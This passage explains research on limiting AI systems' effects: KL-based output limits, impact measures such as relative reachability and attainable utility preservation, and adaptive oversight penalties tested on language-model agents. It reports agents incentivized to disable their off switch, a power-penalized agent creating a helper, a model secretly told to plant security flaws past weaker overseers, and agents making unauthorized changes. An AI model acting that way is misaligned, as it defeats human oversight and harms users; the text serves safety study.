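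A reference can also be sound where it has data and wrong elsewhere. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks trained to control robots by copying experts. In each situation, such a network outputs a bell curve over actions. The curve should widen in unfamiliar situations, where the network has little data, but its variance collapsed towards zero.

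The KL penalty then becomes very large where the reference is least reliable. As with the steering robot, if both curves become a tenth as wide, the same distance between their centres gives a KL 100 times as large. The penalty pulls the learner towards a bad prediction, and its gradients can grow so large that training becomes unstable.

Setting a minimum width would prevent the explosion but would still pull the learner towards the bad guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The learner could then depart from the reference in unfamiliar situations, and it did much better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

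Their remedy conflicts with the one Cohen and colleagues propose. A reference that becomes vaguer in unfamiliar situations makes it easier for a robot to learn, but also for a reward-hacking agent to misbehave. Which remedy is better depends on whether the larger risk is a bad reference or a bad reward.

### What the measurement misses

Developers average the KL over a sample of prompts, so, as with trust regions, a small average can hide a large change on rare prompts. The estimate can also miss rare outputs on the prompts it does cover. If training raises the probability of the earlier one-in-a-million harmful output to one in 1,000, the true KL is 0.006 nats and the true chi-squared divergence is about 1. A sample of 500 outputs from the new model has a 61% chance of not including the harmful output. In that case, every output in the sample is slightly less likely than before training,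 so the usual estimate of either divergence, an average over the sample, is about −0.001, even though the true divergence can't be negative. If the harmful output appears once in the sample, the chi-squared estimate jumps to about 2.

The distances that guard best against rare outputs are also the hardest to estimate, because they depend most on outputs that seldom appear. For a language model, exact next-token probabilities help because they show drift towards a harmful token even when the model doesn't output it. A quantilizer needs no estimate, because its cap follows from how it selects outputs.

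### What an output limit costs

An output limit requires outputs that someone can observe and compare. With text, this means running the base model on everything the new model writes. With finished pictures or an agent's occupancy measure, nobody can calculate the divergence directly, so MIRA used a substitute and ORPO used a second network. The limit also doesn't cover consequences that nobody records.

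A limit on outputs also requires a trusted reference to compare them with. Rudner and colleagues note that expert demonstrations are expensive and often scarce, and for a task that nobody has done well, no such reference exists. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could hold back a system capable of much more than people.

A tight limit blocks wanted changes along with unwanted ones, as it did when a KL penalty kept a model from learning new rules of arithmetic. Suppose the base model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer wants it to succeed every time. The limit must allow a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats, a chi-squared divergence of at least 999, or a probability ratio of at least 1,000. At those minimum limits, an optimizer could instead raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 55% under the KL limit, 3.2%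 under the chi-squared limit, or 0.1% under the ratio cap.

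## How can an agent's effects on the world be limited?

An agent with access to a company's computers can delete the customer database with one keystroke or use a thousand to write a harmless report, so counting its actions or making each one smaller is a poor way to limit its effects. Keeping the agent's occupancy close to that of a trusted base policy works better, but many new tasks have no such policy. Impact measures are output limits that can be used without one. They compare the state of the world after the agent acts with some other state and penalize the difference.

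Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide every such measure into two parts. The baseline is the state used for comparison, and the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance from it. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the actual next state, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline and $\lambda$ is the price of impact.

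An agent can be penalized for irreversible changes instead of forbidden from making them, because some tasks require them. A robot forbidden from doing anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it has to break eggs. A suitable penalty weight $\lambda$ is small enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough that saving a few seconds by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

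### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it can give the agent a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause, which is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and touching the sushi doesn't get it there any sooner. But once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt.

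Ordinary software has the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of reversing an AI agent's edits to a file. If a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edits returned the file exactly to its starting state, which erased the colleague's work. Merging the two sets of changes kept the colleague's paragraph.

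The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own useful work, which is called offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore do best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

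*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so putting it back doesn't reduce the penalty.

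On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. One fix is to simulate the future from both the state after the action and the state after inaction, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment.

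Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, illustrate a drawback of simulated futures with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and gets no reward for closing it. So a baseline that removes the incentive for harmful offsetting also removes the incentive for useful offsetting. One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent while its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

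### Choosing a deviation measure

An obvious deviation measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. Other versions discount it by the number of steps. The unreachability of the baseline state $s'$ from the current state $s$ is then $1-R(s;s')$.

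Unreachability is insensitive to magnitude. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable, and so does breaking a hundred, so the penalty is the same. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals that somebody might later give the agent. If $V_i(s)$ is the most of reward $i$ that the agent could collect from state $s$, and there are $N$ rewards, then

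$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|V_i(s')-V_i(s)\big|.$$

A room of three by three squares has a box in the centre. An agent earns a reward for standing on the centre square, so it has to move the box, which it can push but not pull. The box can be on any of the nine squares and the agent on any of the other eight, which makes 72 states, all reachable at the start. Once the box is against a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, and once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it at all.

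The attainable utility calculation uses nine auxiliary rewards, each equal to 1 if the box ends up on a particular square. The table compares each position with the starting state.

| Position of the box | Reachable states | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 24 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Corner | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

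The other two measures give the agent a reason to keep the box out of the corner, but unreachability does not. Those two agree here because each box position accounts for eight states, but they can differ with other auxiliary rewards.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), compares each action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. The agent receives

$$r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

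where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most of reward $i$ that the agent can collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Dividing by the total still attainable makes the penalty relative to the current situation. Pushing the box to the wall removes six of nine options, and pushing it on into the corner removes two of the remaining three, so each push costs $0.67\lambda$. Under relative reachability with a stepwise baseline, the second push costs only $0.22\lambda$.

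AUP also penalizes increases in what the agent can achieve. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch raises every attainable utility. If AUP penalized only decreases, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. But penalizing increases can also discourage useful changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

### Results in gridworlds

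Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures, and scored the agents on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three environments. With the starting-state baseline, both led the agent to take the sushi. Unreachability failed under every baseline in a gridworld with a box, because the agent pushed the box into a corner. The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each case using the hidden score, which a developer wouldn't have.

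Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds, using randomly chosen auxiliary rewards. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
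| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, without simulated futures | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

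The version without simulated futures failed the off-switch test because the switch takes effect after a delay. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, so it loses almost nothing by doing nothing for one step. Disabling the switch immediately therefore incurs a penalty of at most 1 before scaling, whereas comparing that action with actually being switched off would give a penalty of about 250.

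Surprisingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in the crate gridworld. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that different goals depend on many of the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one. But each random reward assigned a value to every state of a tiny world, so it automatically depended on where the crate was. In a larger world, someone has to choose which details of the world are included in a state.

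Relative reachability also scales poorly, because its exact form compares every pair of states. The room with the box has 5,184 pairs, but a system of 30 on-off switches has about $10^{18}$. AUP only requires learning one set of values for each auxiliary reward.

### Human values come back in

Lindner and colleagues argue that impact measures don't avoid the need to specify everything people care about, even though they are attractive because they seem to. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and earns a reward for production, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste that is mostly toxic, and another produces more waste that is harmless. The penalty favours the toxic reaction because it measures only mass. Changing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one still favours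 the toxic reaction. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

Measuring change in more physical detail doesn't solve this. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument about an AI system that calculates its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. One proposal is to track billions of quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of a stock exchange, but then people have to choose the quantities.

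In the room with the box, the measured impact depends heavily on which auxiliary rewards are used. If the original nine are replaced with nine based on the agent's own final position, a box against a wall has an impact of 0 instead of 0.67, because the agent can still end up on any square. A box in a corner has an impact of 0.11, because the agent loses access to only one square. Relative reachability avoids choosing rewards but gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which means learning part of what people value.

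Both measures also track only what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, whereas its own method addresses harm to other people. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in which an agent penalized for gaining power may be able to create an independent helper that gains it instead.

### When doing nothing is a bad reference

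Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues consider how to design safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. An expert could write a safe default policy, but this takes time and isn't always possible.

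Simulating the future makes the problem worse. If an agent considers jumping, the simulated agent does nothing after taking off, so it can't prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

Chaotic environments cause a different problem, because every action in them has a large measured impact. A robot that crosses a street may change the weather months later, so the world soon differs in countless ways from how it would have been if the robot hadn't moved. Either the agent does nothing, or $\lambda$ is so low that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. The problem is worse for agents that predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

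Lindner and colleagues favour an earlier suggestion to compare probability distributions over futures instead of single futures. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% each day whether or not the robot moves. Two independently sampled futures, one in which it moves and one in which it doesn't, would disagree about rain on 42% of days on average, even though the total variation between the two weather distributions is zero. Comparing distributions would make an impact measure a limit on drift, with inaction as the base policy. In 2021, they knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

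The weight $\lambda$ on the impact penalty is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values can be very small, so a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

### Adjusting the penalty to observed violations

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the fixed $\lambda$ with one that changes as violations occur. In each situation, the main agent has several possible actions and rates the usefulness $U(s,a)$ of each. One of them is a cautious baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Overseers, which can be weaker models, also score every action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for the action and for the baseline:

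$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

This is AUP's formula with the overseers' scores in place of attainable utilities. The system takes the action with the highest $U-\lambda_t\Delta$, observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate of violations and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions reverse the increase from one violation.

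After $n$ actions, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a price high enough to make the system choose the baseline action in every situation. To see why, add up all the updates. The average loss equals $\alpha+(\lambda_n-\lambda_0)/(\eta n)$, so it can stay above the target only if $\lambda$ keeps rising. But once $\lambda$ passes $\bar\lambda$, the system takes only the baseline action, no losses occur, and $\lambda$ falls again. If $\bar\lambda=3$ and $\lambda$ starts at zero, the settings above guarantee a rate of at most 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000.

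The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but the baseline action must never cause a loss, every other action must have a penalty above zero, and there must be finitely many states and actions. The system must also observe each loss accurately and immediately. Overman and Bayati prove that bounded delays and random errors that average to zero weaken the bound only temporarily, while a systematic error can weaken it permanently.

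The long-run bound holds even if the overseers are poor. If they can hardly tell harmful actions from harmless ones, $\lambda$ rises until the system mostly takes the baseline action, which makes the system less useful.

The guarantee limits how often violations happen, not how bad the worst one is. With a 5% target, one action in twenty can have a loss of 1, and that action could delete the database. Long safe periods also lower $\lambda$, which can make violations attractive again. Overman and Bayati say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Setting $\alpha=0$ would stop $\lambda$ from ever falling and cap the total loss at 11 in the example, but the system might eventually take only the baseline action.

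They also compared their method with AUP at a fixed $\lambda$ in a gridworld where an agent crosses land inhabited by animals. In summer, when animals were common, the adjustable method did less harm (61 versus 88) and waited less. In winter it did more harm (55 versus 19) but explored 36 squares instead of 19. These figures come from single runs of 70 steps against one fixed value of $\lambda$, so they don't show which method is generally better.

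### Tests on language-model agents

Few researchers have tested impact measures on language-model agents. Overman and Bayati's experiments come closest, although their penalty compares overseers' ratings and doesn't directly measure changes in the world.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put different amounts of effort into three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch was the baseline.

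For comparison, the last column of the table shows the share of problems a developer would solve by choosing at random between the least and most thorough patches, with the odds set to give the same rate of flawed patches. This share is calculated from their results.

| Target | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
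| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flawed patches close to or below each target, but it solved at most four more problems out of 300 than random choice would have. The overseers' scores therefore seem to have added little here. Unlike random choice, the method works without anyone knowing the rate of flawed patches in advance. When the chance of a flaw jumped from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the method accepted 6.1% flawed patches against a target of 5%, while an adaptive majority vote accepted 18.2%.

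They also tested the method on text adventure games with moral choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed violations in 30% of its steps and scored 435 points. With a 10% target, the agent committed violations in 8.2% of its steps and scored 332. Always taking the baseline action scored 250. A language model counted the violations, and the baseline was the action with the lowest count, so the method's assumption that the baseline is safe held by construction.

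Other work on language-model agents relies on explicit rules about which changes are acceptable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. For example, a model asked to cancel one meeting was not authorized to cancel the whole series. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these changes happened because the models guessed when a request was ambiguous. On unambiguous tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 4.1% of successful runs. Telling three of the models to follow a confirmation policy cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

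Reversibility, the idea behind relative reachability, also appears in rules for approving an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action by how fully later actions could reverse or compensate for it, and gives zero to any action with effects outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi rate software tools on a five-level scale, from those that only read data to those whose effects nobody can undo. The ratings depend heavily on judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, only 75 matched the original draft. Many of the differences concerned who might already have seen a change and who had the authority to reverse it.
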